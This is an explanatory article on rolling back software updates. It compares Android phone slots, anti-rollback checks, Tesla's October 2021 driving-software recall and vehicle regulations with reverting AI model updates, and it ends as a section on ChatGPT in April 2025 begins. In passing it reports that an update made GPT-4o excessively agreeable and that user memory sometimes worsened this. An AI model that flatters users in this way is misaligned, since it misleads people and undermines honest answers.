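# What firmware rollback suggests for reverting AI model updates that perform worse

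## What is saved before an update, in a device and in an AI service

A rollback restores an earlier version of whichever part of a running system an update changed. Engineers who design phones, routers and cars plan for rollbacks because a device that fails during an update may be hard to reach and expensive to repair. Companies that offer large AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, also replace those models and the software around them, and some of the new versions behave worse than the old ones. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, the company then restored an earlier version. How much of the engineers' practice applies to AI services depends first on what each kind of system consists of and which parts someone has saved.

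### Firmware, images and flashing

Firmware is software that controls a device's hardware at a low level. It is stored in nonvolatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Almost all electronic devices contain firmware, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Firmware may be the only software in a simple appliance, while in a phone or laptop it supports a much larger operating system.

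Engineers usually handle firmware as an image, a complete copy of the software a device runs, stored as one unit. Moran (2021), in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) guide for small connected devices, notes that an image is often a compressed archive containing the program code, the configuration data and even the entire file system. Moran also uses the word for a file that covers only part of a device's software. A complete image is useful as a backup because engineers can restore all the software from it without having to remember how the pieces fitted together.

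Flashing is the writing of a new image into a device's permanent memory. In the simplest designs, the new image overwrites the old one, so if the power fails partway through, the memory holds parts of two programs and the device may not start. A complete flash can also go wrong if the image contains an error or is meant for a different hardware revision. Engineers call a device that no longer starts a brick. Often the owner cannot fix it by installing another update, because the failed update destroyed the software that would receive one. The repair may then need a cable and special equipment, or a new part.

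A saved image of the earlier version solves this. In many devices, a small program called the bootloader runs first, checks the firmware and starts it. Under the IETF guide, the bootloader can recover from a failed check only by selecting other valid firmware or obtaining some. Selecting other firmware requires the old image to still be on the device, which therefore holds at least three images: the bootloader, the old firmware and the new firmware. Designers generally exclude the bootloader, or a minimal part of it, from updates because a failed update there would also disable recovery. Obtaining firmware requires less storage, since the device can keep a small recovery image that only fetches and reinstalls the firmware, but the device is out of use in the meantime.

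A phone has room to store two full systems. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes a design in which an Android phone has two slots, storage areas that each hold a full system image, so that one slot can receive an update while the phone runs from the other.

Arm's *Programming model*, a chapter of the chip designer's specification for firmware updates, describes a trial that determines when a device can discard its old image. The device installs the new image and runs it while keeping the old one in a second location. Software on the device must then explicitly accept the new image. If the software rejects it, or the device restarts before it is accepted, the device returns to the old image. The old image expires only after the new one is accepted, and the device must erase it before another update can begin. The test that a new version must pass before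 the device keeps it is called a health check.

An old version can also be dangerous to keep, because it may contain a security flaw that the update repaired. An attacker who tricks the device into installing the old version brings the flaw back. The IETF guide therefore requires devices to resist this attack even when the old image is genuine. Such safeguards are generally called anti-rollback, and they stop a device from running versions older than a set minimum. This conflicts with keeping a backup, and Arm gives the conflict as a reason for the trial stage, which lets software test a new image before accepting it, without breaking the anti-rollback policy.

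### The parts of an AI service

The closest equivalent to a firmware image in an AI service is the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. A company can copy them exactly, like any other file. But a firmware image can hold all of a device's software, while the weights are only one of at least eight parts of an AI service. A company can change any of these parts, alone or together, and the user may notice only that the answers are different.

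New weights usually come from post-training, the later training that shapes a model's manner, helpfulness and safety. Most updates redo this stage without repeating the expensive earlier training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes each major update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, as new post-training of this kind. Some companies let developers request a pinned version by name, which is a dated model version that does not change. Developers may also have a fine-tune, a version of a model trained further for one customer or task. A fine-tune depends on the model it started from, so it does not automatically carry over when the company moves to a new one.

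Other changes need no training. A company can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, like any other text. It can also change settings such as reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about the company's programming tool partly to a lower default for reasoning effort and partly to a new line in the system prompt.

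An AI service may use safety filters, which are separate programs that check requests or answers. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* how developers can detect that a filter has blocked a request to Anthropic's Fable 5 model and send the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead. Anthropic's own applications can make this switch automatically, and an Anthropic help page tells users how to turn it off so that a blocked request pauses the conversation. The same question can therefore go to different models depending on the filter and the user's settings. If Anthropic made the filter stricter, some users would get answers from a different model even though neither model had changed.

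Routing has the same effect on a larger scale. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it offered several models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower one for harder problems, based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and any explicit request from the user. Smaller versions of both models take over when a user reaches a usage limit.

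All of this runs on a serving system, the hardware and software that run a model and deliver its answers. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Faults in the serving system can make answers worse even when the weights have not changed. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reported that Anthropic attributed a run of bad answers in August and September 2025 to infrastructure bugs alone.

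Finally, the service keeps the history of each conversation and the memories about users that it carries from one conversation to the next. Engineers call this state, meaning whatever a system accumulates while running. State also affects behaviour. OpenAI found cases in which user memory worsened the behaviour of an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

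### Which parts are files

A company that wanted to put back yesterday's service in full would need something different for each part.

| Part | Form | What a return to yesterday's version takes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed file | An exact copy, and machines to run it |
| Fine-tune | Fixed file, tied to one model | The fine-tune and the model it started from |
| System prompt | Text | The earlier wording |
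| Settings | A few values | The earlier values |
| Safety filters | Programs or small models, with rules | Copies of the programs and of the rules |
| Router | A model in continuous training | A copy that someone saved on the right day |
| Serving system | Code and configuration on a changing set of machines | The earlier code, and hardware that behaves as before |
| User memory and history | State | A snapshot, at the cost of everything users added since |

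The first five rows are files, and a company can store exact copies of them. The difficulty is keeping track of which prompt, settings and filters were used with which weights. A full record needs this information because a prompt written for one model may work badly with another.

The router is harder to classify because OpenAI trains it continuously on signals from use, including when users switch models by hand, which responses they prefer and the measured correctness of answers. At any moment it is a file like the others, but a previous version exists only if someone saved a copy, and a copy from last month reflects last month's users and models. The serving system's code and configuration are also files, but the load on its machines and the share of requests that each kind of chip handles vary through the day.

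User memory is state in the full sense. It is easy to copy, but restoring an old copy would delete anything important that users told the service after the copy was made.

### Five requirements for a rollback

A working rollback needs an intact earlier version, a definition of failure, a way to detect failure, a fast way to switch back, and state that the earlier version can still use. Firmware engineers have had to provide all of these, and each has a counterpart in an AI service.

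NIST's *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026), written for operators of industrial equipment, recommends storing a hash of each backup and checking it before any restoration to confirm that the backup is intact. A hash is a short code computed from the backup's contents, and it changes if they do. The guide also recommends practising restorations regularly on equipment that is not in production. Its list of things to keep includes firmware, configuration files, licence keys and the supporting software needed to reinstall everything. For AI models, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) makes a strong promise to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but the weights are only one row of the table.

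Failure is easy to define for the worst firmware faults, such as a hash that does not match or a device that does not start. An updated AI model can respond promptly and fluently to every request and still be worse than the model before it, so the definition of failure has to refer to the quality of the answers. Something the old version did acceptably and the new version does worse is usually called a regression. An item-level regression is a single test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, regardless of the average score. Since a new model may gain on some items and lose on others, somebody has to decide which losses, and how many, justify going back. Writers on rollback in ordinary software can leave this question aside. In an article for AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, the engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri assumes that both versions work as expected and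 deals only with errors that arise in moving between them.

A company can define failure clearly and still have no way to detect it. In the IETF design, a component called a status tracker shows the operator which devices have received an update, which are still waiting and whether errors have occurred. The timing of detection matters as well as its accuracy. Under Arm's scheme, a device can recover from a fault that appears during the trial by restarting, but if the same fault appears a week after acceptance, the backup may already have been erased. The operator of an AI service can test a model before release, try it on a small share of users and read complaints afterwards, and each method can catch a different kind of fault at a different time.

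The speed of switching back depends on how ready the earlier version is to run. NIST's guide for industrial operators distinguishes hot backups, which can take over immediately, from warm ones, which allow a quick recovery, and cold ones, which need a full rebuild before service resumes. Archived weights are a cold backup because they need a large number of machines to serve the public. Anthropic says in its commitments that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves, so it retires models but keeps their weights. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* records that the model, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. A model that was serving the public until this morning is a much warmer backup than one that left service a year ago, so a company that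 notices a fault late may also take longer to revert.

Usable state is the easiest requirement to overlook. Pokkunuri gives the example of an update that starts compressing data before saving it. The old version cannot read data saved by the new one, so going back produces errors even though the old program is intact. His remedy is to split the change in two. The first part enables all servers to read the new format while they still write the old one. The second, usually a few days later, switches them to writing the new format. Android had the same problem. Phones could return to an earlier system, but Rosenberg and Lawrence (2018) pointed out in *Userdata FS Checkpointing* that Android did not support running an old system on user data that a newer one had modified. According to the Android Open Source Project, Android 10 added a checkpoint that lets a phone restore the user's data along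 with the system when an update fails.

In an AI service, the format of saved data may not be an obstacle, since one model can read text that another wrote, but the content may be. An earlier model that takes over mid-conversation receives the newer model's answers as input, along with any memories the service saved in the meantime, and these can influence what it writes next.

Storing the old weights meets the requirement of an intact earlier version, at least for the model itself. Which of the other four requirements does a company meet when it tries to revert an AI update?

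## Android phones: two slots and an automatic return

Android phones are a useful first comparison for AI services because their rollback has to work without an engineer. The phone's software must detect that an update has failed and return to the earlier version with the owner's data intact. Recent phones can do this only during a new version's first start, and only for faults that keep it from starting properly. Soon afterwards the old version is gone, and a security rule may block a return to it anyway.

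### An update from slot B to slot A

Each slot is a set of partitions, or separate sections of the phone's permanent storage. A system running from one slot normally leaves the other slot's partitions alone. The bootloader uses three marks to decide which slot to start. A slot is *bootable* if it holds a complete system that the phone could start from. It is *active* if the bootloader will choose it at the next start, so only one slot can be active at a time. It is *successful* if its system has passed a health check. According to U-Boot's *Android A/B updates*, a guide for an open-source bootloader, the marks are stored in a small partition outside both slots, with an optional backup in case a write is interrupted.

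According to the Android Open Source Project, a background program called update_engine starts the update by marking slot B as successful, if it isn't already marked, and slot A as unbootable. This stops the bootloader from falling back to slot A while it holds parts of two versions. The program then downloads a list of operations and performs them in order. Some unpack new data and write it to slot A. Others read data from slot B, apply a patch and write the result to slot A, so the old system is both the backup and a source of data for the new one.

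After the last write, update_engine reads all the new partitions back and compares them with the expected hashes. This catches a damaged download or a faulty write before the phone boots from the new partitions. Some updates also include a program that must run at this point, from the new slot, while the old system is still running. If any step fails, the phone stays on slot B and can try again later, possibly with a different package.

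If every step succeeds, update_engine makes slot A active, and the bootloader tries it at the next restart. Under the Android Open Source Project's instructions for bootloaders, each newly activated slot has a counter of remaining tries, usually set to three. Each start from a slot not yet marked successful reduces the counter by one. If the counter reaches zero and slot A still isn't marked successful, the bootloader marks it as unbootable and selects another slot that is marked successful, in this case slot B. If no such slot exists, the phone opens its recovery system or displays an error.

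Only the new Android system, once it is running, can mark itself as successful; the bootloader must never do this. A version that crashes before doing so therefore counts as a failure, without anyone having to identify the fault.

| Stage | Slot B (old version) | Slot A (new version) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Bootable, active, successful | An older system or invalid data |
| Writing the new version | Bootable, active, successful | Unbootable |
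| Waiting for the restart, and during the first start | Bootable, successful | Bootable, active |
| New version accepted | Bootable, successful | Bootable, active, successful |
| New version rejected after the last attempt | Bootable, active, successful | Unbootable |

The phone restarts a few times during the return. Google's update software typically does not notify the owner of the return, so the owner may believe that the update worked.

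### What counts as success

The health check is narrow. When the new system first starts, a program called update_verifier reads the parts listed in the update package. During the read, dm-verity compares the data with signed hashes, and a mismatch makes the phone restart, which uses up one of its attempts. The program's source code, from the Android Open Source Project (2015), contains no test of any feature an owner would use, such as placing a call or opening an app. If the list of parts is missing or dm-verity is switched off, the program logs a warning and skips the check, and the new version can still receive its mark.

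The Android Open Source Project defines a successful slot as one that should be able to boot, run and update itself. The ability to update matters most, because a phone that can install an update can be repaired remotely by its manufacturer. When a phone begins its next update, update_engine therefore marks the current slot as successful even if major components are broken. The documentation gives the example of a user interface that keeps crashing. Such a phone may be useless to its owner until it is repaired, and an AI model that answered every request badly would pass an equivalent test.

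Android has other remedies for a system that crashes after it has been running for a while. The Android Open Source Project's *Rescue Party* describes a feature, introduced in Android 8.0, that starts when the central system process restarts more than five times in five minutes, or when an essential app crashes more than five times in 30 seconds. The feature clears or resets progressively more of the phone's settings and data, pausing after each step to check whether the phone recovers. The last step prompts the owner to do a factory reset, which is almost the opposite of a rollback because it erases the owner's data and leaves the new software in place.

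Android can also update certain modules separately from the full image, and Google can roll those modules back from its servers. But a phone has to finish starting before it can receive the instruction to roll back. Nicoara (2023), in a change titled *Adding reboot throttling*, noted that Rescue Party could prevent this. It restarted a crashing phone and offered a factory reset as soon as it detected the crashes. If the owner kept declining the reset, the phone never finished starting, even though a rollback from the server might have saved it. The change slowed the restarts down.

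Designers can choose a broader test. Aktualizr-lite, an updater for embedded Linux devices, also checks whether the device's applications start. If one fails to start after a system update, the updater reinstalls the previous system, restarts the device and restores the previous applications, according to *Update Rollback* in its documentation. This catches updates that let the device start normally but keep an application from starting. It would still accept an application that starts but gives wrong results, the kind of failure that matters most for an AI model.

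### User data that a newer version has changed

The two slots hold two copies of the system, but the phone has only one copy of the owner's messages, photos and settings. A new version that fails may already have changed data that the old one needs.

During the first start, Android therefore runs the integrity check before it starts zygote, the process from which it launches apps and many system services. The Android Open Source Project explains that those services could make irreversible changes that would prevent a safe rollback. If the check finds corruption, the phone can return to slot B with its data unchanged since it last ran from that slot.

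The early check cannot help with an uncorrupted system that contains a bug. Such a system passes the check, starts its services, changes some data and then crashes. The Android 10 checkpoint covers this case. If the new version fails, the phone discards every change to user data since the first restart. F2FS, a common file system, can return to an earlier state by itself. For other file systems, Android adds a layer between the file system and the storage. Before this layer allows a write, it copies whatever a restoration would need into free space.

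Android makes the changes permanent late in the start-up, before it begins saving new pictures, videos or text messages, so an owner whose phone goes back to the old version loses nothing they created. A checkpoint that lasted a week would protect against faults that take longer to appear, but restoring it would delete a week of photos and messages.

The checkpoint covers the file system, but some encryption keys are stored elsewhere. If the new version deleted one of these keys, restoring the checkpoint would not bring it back, and the files it encrypted would be unreadable. Android therefore waits to delete keys until the changes to the data are permanent.

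Phones with checkpoints accept the new system and its changes to user data in one procedure. In code from the Android Open Source Project (2018), the phone marks the slot as successful and then commits the data. On these phones, update_verifier leaves the marking to this later procedure, so a new version has to pass the integrity check and also get through most of the start-up.

The same code makes an exception when storage is short. A checkpoint uses free space, and if less than 100 MiB remains, the phone by default commits at once, accepting the new version before startup has finished and without further evidence that the update works. A manufacturer can change this setting so that the phone restarts and abandons the changes instead.

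### How long the old version survives

In the original two-slot design, the old system stays in slot B after the new one is accepted, until the next update overwrites it. With monthly security updates, that could be several weeks. During this time, Android returns to the old system only if the new one can no longer boot, so the backup protects against damage to slot A but not against poor behaviour.

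A full second slot takes up a lot of storage. The Android Open Source Project's *Frequently asked questions* explains how the first Pixel phones, released in October 2016, reduced the space needed. About half of the system partition was app code that the manufacturer had compiled in advance so that apps would start faster. Google put these files in the empty slot at the factory, and the phone copied them to the user's storage when it first started. The remaining overhead was 320 MiB, or about 2% of the storage on a 16 GiB phone and 4% on an 8 GiB phone. The project advised against the design for 4 GiB phones.

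In return, a failed installation no longer left the owner with a dead phone, as it usually had under the older, single-copy design. Owners may also have updated sooner. As of May 2017, 95% of Pixel owners were running the latest security update after a month, compared with 87% of owners of Google's Nexus phones. The two groups had different phones, so the second slot may not explain the whole difference.

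System images have grown since then, and Android now mainly uses a design called Virtual A/B, which does without a second copy of most partitions. The Android Open Source Project's *Virtual A/B overview* compares the storage needs of four designs, using the sizes of Pixel's system and updates:

| Design | Permanent space for the system | Extra space during an update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 4.5 GB | 1.4 GB | 5.9 GB |
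| Two full slots | 9 GB | None | 9 GB |
| Virtual A/B | 4.5 GB | 3.8 GB | 8.3 GB |
| Virtual A/B, compressed | 4.5 GB | 2.1 GB | 6.6 GB |

Virtual A/B still keeps two copies of the partitions that the bootloader uses. For everything else, the phone leaves the old system in place and writes only the differences to a separate area called a snapshot. After the restart, the phone runs the new version by reading the old data and the snapshot together. At this stage, the phone can roll back simply by ignoring the snapshot, because the old system is still complete. Once the new version has passed its health check, the phone merges the snapshot into the main partitions, which overwrites the old data and frees the snapshot's storage.

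The phone therefore keeps the old version for a much shorter time. The cleanup code from the Android Open Source Project (2020) waits until the phone has finished starting and the new slot is marked successful. It then starts the merge after a delay that the manufacturer can set to up to 600 seconds, with a default of zero. In the code that Hong revised in *Merge changes from topic "libsnapshot_flash"*, a comment labels the start of the merge the "Point of no return". If the phone restarts during the merge, it resumes merging instead of returning to the old version. When the merge is complete, the cleanup code marks the other slot as unbootable.

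The merge is quick. The Android Open Source Project's *Implement Virtual A/B* reports tests on a Pixel 8 Pro in which it took between 77 and 133 seconds, depending on the type of update and the compression method. The snapshots took up between 2.05 GB and 6.39 GB. If an owner installs an update overnight and discovers in the morning that the camera no longer works, the phone will usually have no old system left to return to.

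Two full slots required 4.5 GB of additional permanent storage and kept the old version for weeks. Virtual A/B saves that space but keeps the old version for only minutes. The shorter period is little loss for the phone, because Android's automatic return works only during the first start in either design. But a company that wanted to revert an update because of complaints would need the longer period.

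### Keeping out a vulnerable old version

Reinstalling an old version of Android can turn a temporary break-in into a permanent one. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes an attacker whose access would normally end when the phone restarts. The attacker uses that access to install an older, more vulnerable version of Android, then exploits that version to gain lasting control.

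Anti-rollback adds a check of age to the check of the manufacturer's signature. In the system that the Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes, each image carries one or more numbers, called rollback indexes, inside its signed data. The manufacturer raises them as it finds and fixes security flaws. The phone stores a minimum for each index in tamper-evident storage, where the bootloader can detect interference from the running system. A locked phone starts an image only if every index in the image is at least as high as the corresponding minimum:

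rollback index *n* ≥ stored minimum *n*, for every *n*

In the project's example, one slot has indexes of 42 and 101 and the other has 43 and 103. If the stored minimums are 42 and 101, the phone can start from either slot. If the minimums rise to 43 and 103, the bootloader rejects the first slot because both its indexes are too low, even though its contents are undamaged.

Android raises the minimum version that the bootloader accepts only after the slot holding the new version has been marked successful. If the phone raised the minimum on installing an update, a failed update would leave the owner with a new version that did not work and an old version that the bootloader would reject. The phone can, for example, wait until the first restart after the new version is marked successful. Until the minimum rises, the bootloader still accepts the old version, so the phone can return to it automatically.

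The Android Open Source Project explains in similar terms why the two mechanisms don't conflict. When a new version fails to start and the phone returns to the "previous" one, anti-rollback still treats the previous version as current, because the new one has never started successfully. The project says that after a successful start, rollback protection prevents the phone from going back, which slightly overstates the rule. If an update fixes no security flaw and the manufacturer leaves the indexes unchanged, the older image still passes the comparison. On a phone with Virtual A/B, though, the merge has probably already removed that image.

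The project also describes a more permissive policy for operating systems that let users go back to a previous version at any time. Under this policy, the phone sets the minimum to the highest value that still allows every bootable slot to start. The old version stays available, along with its security flaws. The bootloader must also verify all the slots at every start, which can slow startup. A compatibility rule in the Android Open Source Project's *9.10. Device Integrity* requires Android phones to have rollback protection for the partitions that Android uses.

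An owner can override the rule by unlocking the bootloader, which allows the phone to start older images. The owner must confirm this on the phone itself, and unlocking erases all user data. An unlocked phone also shows a warning for at least ten seconds every time it starts. These conditions make it hard for an attacker to use the override unnoticed, but they also make it a poor option for someone who only wants to return to the previous version.

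### When the backup is too old to start

The two protections can conflict, as they did on Google's own phones. In May 2025, Google raised the minimum bootloader version on its Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 phones to block earlier bootloaders with security flaws. It did the same in May 2026 for the Pixel 10, 10 Pro, 10 Pro XL and 10 Pro Fold, according to a warning that 9to5Google reproduced. After installing either update, owners could no longer flash and start older builds of the same Android release.

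Each slot on these phones has its own copy of the bootloader, and the update replaces only one of them. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* explains how this can leave a phone unable to start. After the phone starts successfully from the updated slot, the inactive slot still contains the older bootloader. If the owner later flashes a build that fails to start, the phone automatically switches to the inactive slot, but the bootloader there is now below the minimum version, so the phone cannot start at all. Without anti-rollback, the same switch might have let the phone start.

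Google tells people who flash their phones by hand to start the new version once and then install the same full update again, so that both slots contain a usable bootloader. This restores the backup, but as a second copy of the new version. It protects the phone against damage to one copy, but not against a fault that both copies share.

Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026) reported complaints that Pixels in certain deep recovery states were effectively unusable because only Google had the tools or signed images needed to restore them. Users had raised the problem for years, and Google had not provided a solution.

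An owner who wants to escape a bad update and an attacker who wants to reinstall a vulnerable version both need the bootloader to accept an older version, and the version number doesn't show which of them is making the request. Better engineering can reduce this conflict but not remove it. Android uses timing to separate the two cases. Until the phone accepts the new version, it allows a return to the old one, because the return is probably a recovery. After that, it treats a return to any version below the minimum as a possible attack.

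The automatic return works well for faults that appear at once. A longer trial would give people more time to notice slower faults, but it would also leave the old security flaws available for longer. A manufacturer could in principle sign the old software again with a higher rollback index, but this would restore the security flaw along with the working features. The usual remedy for a fault found the next day is another update that keeps the security fix and repairs the damage. Until the manufacturer has written, tested and distributed that update, the owner is left with the faulty version. Vehicle rules put more weight on recovery and require manufacturers to plan for restoring earlier software after a failed update.

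## Tesla in October 2021: a driving update withdrawn within a day

In October 2021, some Tesla cars installed an update to the company's Full Self-Driving Beta without any error and started normally, but then behaved dangerously on the road. Despite its name, the beta assisted drivers and did not make the car autonomous. Its firmware included neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from training, to interpret video from the car's cameras. The case therefore has features of both an ordinary firmware fault and a fault in an AI service.

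### From release to correction

Tesla had planned to release version 10.3 of the beta on Friday, October 22. Reuters, in a story carried by Gadgets 360 (2021), reported that chief executive Elon Musk announced a delay on Saturday because the company's own testers had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights. Tesla's testing caught this fault before any customer encountered it, but missed another.

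Tesla described what followed in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The company sent release 2021.36.5.2 to the beta's limited group of early users late on Saturday, and on Sunday morning customers began to report false warnings of a collision ahead and cars that braked by themselves for no reason. According to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*, some drivers experienced this constantly, even at a safe distance from other vehicles, and people online called the update "terrifying" and "almost undrivable".

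Tesla acted within hours, cancelling the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it disabled forward-collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to the nearest available version, or did both.

Drivers whose update was cancelled only had to wait for the new features. Disabling the two safety features stopped the false alarms, but the car would then not warn its driver or brake automatically in a real emergency. Reverting the software removed the fault along with whatever 10.3 had improved. Musk announced on Sunday that Tesla was "rolling back to 10.2 temporarily", but some users told Reuters or posted online that they had lost the beta entirely.

 

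For those cars, the nearest available version may have lacked the beta. Tesla's report does not give the number of cars each measure applied to, so how many went back to older software is unknown.

By Sunday evening, engineers had found the cause and written a corrected release, 2021.36.5.3. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, about a day after the first complaints and a day and a half after the faulty release. It restored collision warnings and emergency braking in each car that installed it. By the following Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had installed the correction or a later version. In December, Tesla revised the total to 11,728 cars and reported that all of them had been corrected by November 12.

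The rollback was therefore a stopgap. It protected some drivers for a day or so while engineers prepared a newer version, which all the cars ended up running. It helped that Tesla kept records of which firmware it had released to each car, so it could find the affected ones, and that it had limited the release to a small group. For comparison, NHTSA was then investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 765,000 US vehicles.

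### A communication fault between two chips

The fault began when a car woke from Sentry Mode, which monitors the surroundings of a parked car, or from Summon Standby Mode, which keeps the car ready to move on a remote command. In these modes, one of two onboard chips sleeps to save power. The new firmware interrupted communication between the chips as the car woke, which could make the neural networks that process video on one chip run less consistently.

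When other vehicles were nearby, the inconsistency could produce negative values for an object's velocity. Tesla's report does not explain what a negative value meant, but presumably the software calculated that a vehicle ahead was getting closer when it was not. The warning and braking systems then responded to a nonexistent danger.

Tesla attributed the fault to how the networks ran and did not mention their training. The nearest equivalent in an AI service is a fault in the serving system, which restoring the old weights alone would not fix. Tesla avoided this problem because its firmware releases included both the networks and the surrounding code, so a car that reverted to an earlier release got earlier versions of both.

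A health check like Android's would have accepted the release, because every affected car could start, receive commands and install another update. Even a short test drive might have missed the fault if the car had not first been asleep in one of the two modes. Musk argued on the Sunday that a public beta was needed because internal testers could not cover every hardware configuration in all conditions. That is true in general, but it is a weaker defence of this release, because Tesla's engineers reproduced the fault on the day they learned of it and so could have tested for it.

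Drivers alerted Tesla to the fault instead. By October 27, Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related to it, about one for every 300 affected cars. So few reports were enough because the symptom was hard to miss or misinterpret. Each time a car braked on a clear road, it also sounded a chime and displayed a message. But a person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may not be able to tell a bad answer from a good one.

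The drivers also carried the risk that unexpected braking would cause a collision with the vehicle behind, which a rollback could not have undone. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths from the fault.

### Why one night of testing was enough

Tesla's engineers found that the same sequence of events produced the fault every time. This made the correction easy to check, because if they repeated the sequence on the new release and the fault did not appear, they had good evidence that it was gone. They had also traced the fault to a single cause, so they could repair that and leave the rest of the release alone.

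A regression in a chatbot is usually a change in how often a fault occurs. Suppose an updated model gives a harmful answer to 2% of requests of a certain kind, and engineers test a proposed correction with 100 such requests. Even if the correction does nothing, the chance of seeing no harmful answers is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The engineers would need 149 harmless answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and more for a rarer fault. They would also need a reliable way to judge each answer, whereas Tesla's engineers only had to see whether the car issued a false warning or braked.

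The cause may also be harder to isolate in an AI model, because new post-training can change many behaviours at once and there may be no single line of code to correct. A full rollback is therefore more valuable to an AI company than it was to Tesla, since a quick, well-tested correction is less likely to be available.

### What UN Regulation 156 requires

An international regulation on vehicle software updates already existed when Tesla released its update. Zastrow (2021), chairman of a carmakers' technical committee, reports in the presentation *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* that a United Nations forum adopted it in June 2020 and that it entered into force in January 2021. The regulation is part of type approval, in which an authority certifies a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer must hold a certificate for its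 update procedures, valid for up to three years, and the authority tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the measures the manufacturer documented.

The original text appears in the Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea, the Spanish edition of the EU's official journal, as *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021). It requires that after a failed or interrupted wireless update, a vehicle be able either to restore the previous version or to enter a safe state, in which it operates without unreasonable risk. Zastrow's summary mentions only the restoration, but a manufacturer can comply by providing the safe state instead.

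India's AIS 190 standard has the same clause. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), a guide from an Indian vehicle-testing centre, advises using a safe state when returning to the previous version is impossible or undesirable. The manufacturer defines the safe state, which may leave the vehicle with fewer functions. Tesla did something similar when it disabled two features, although a manufacturer would have to justify the claim that a car without automatic emergency braking carries no unreasonable risk.

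Regulation 156 also allows a vehicle to start an update only if it has enough power to finish and, if necessary, to return to the old version or reach a safe state. Afterwards, the manufacturer must have a way to tell the user whether the update succeeded. The owner of an Android phone typically doesn't learn this after the phone automatically returns to its old version.

The manufacturer must also record the configuration of approved systems before and after each update. For software that carries an identification number under the regulation, the record includes version numbers and integrity data such as hashes. But the regulation does not require the manufacturer to keep the old software ready to install once an update has succeeded.

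### Where the regulation applies

The regulation covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers and several kinds of agricultural vehicle if their software can be updated. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* (2026) lists 61 contracting parties. Countries in the underlying 1958 agreement can make the regulation compulsory, as Japan did in stages from 2020.

The EU has also phased it in, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026), a page from VCA, the UK's vehicle approval authority. Since July 2022, it has applied to new types of mass-produced vehicle whose manufacturers send updates affecting approved characteristics after registration. Since July 2024, it has applied to new types more generally. In July 2026, the EU extended it to new complete vehicles whose manufacturers send such updates, including vehicles of older types.

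The United States has no type-approval system, so the regulation does not apply there.

The UN forum adopted amendments to the regulation in November 2025, and the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026), a formal notice to member countries, made them binding from June 4, 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) summarises them as an update to the provisions on software identification numbers, the codes that link a vehicle's software to its approvals. It mentions no change to the rule on failed updates.

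### When an update installs correctly but behaves worse

The regulation does not define a failed update, but it defines execution as the installation and activation of a downloaded update. In the English wording reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, the manufacturer must be able to inform the user of the update's "success (or failure)" after execution. This wording, the pairing of "failed" and "interrupted", and the rule about power suggest that the drafters were thinking of failed installations.

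ICAT's guidance on the Indian clause supports that reading. In it, ICAT asks manufacturers to explain how a vehicle recovers in cases such as a power cut, a lost mobile signal or the failure of an electronic control unit, one of the small computers that run a car's systems. All of these can stop an installation, and the vehicle can detect them without a driver's help. The list is open-ended, and the regulation does not expressly exclude an update that installs properly and then makes the car brake for no reason. Still, on the most natural reading, Tesla's release would not have counted as a failed update.

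The regulation deals with the quality of an update before its release. The manufacturer must show that it has suitable methods for checking its software and record that each update passed. ICAT says the purpose is to ensure that an update works as intended, and it recommends regression testing. But this approach has limits, because by its own account Tesla tested 10.3, found a regression, delayed the release and still sent out a version with a dangerous fault.

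If a vehicle built to satisfy the regulation can restore its previous software after a power cut, the manufacturer might still be able to use the same mechanism later, after complaints. But a manufacturer could also comply with a design that discards the old version within minutes, as newer Android phones do.

US recall law filled this gap for Tesla's drivers because it applied to what the cars did on the road. Tesla listed the false warnings and braking as a safety defect in all the affected cars, even though each had installed the release correctly. The law did not require Tesla to restore the old version, and the company met its obligation with the corrected one. The formal process was also much slower than the repair. Tesla decided on a recall on Tuesday, a day after it began sending out the correction, and planned to mail letters to owners on December 28. The recall also depended on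 a risk of collision. If 10.3 had only made the cars hesitant or unpleasant to drive, Tesla might not have had to report the regression.

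## ChatGPT in April 2025: a full return to the previous model

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI had no corrected model ready, so it returned all users to the previous version and left them there while it worked on the problem. Tesla, by contrast, had a corrected release only a day or so after it went back to its older driving software.

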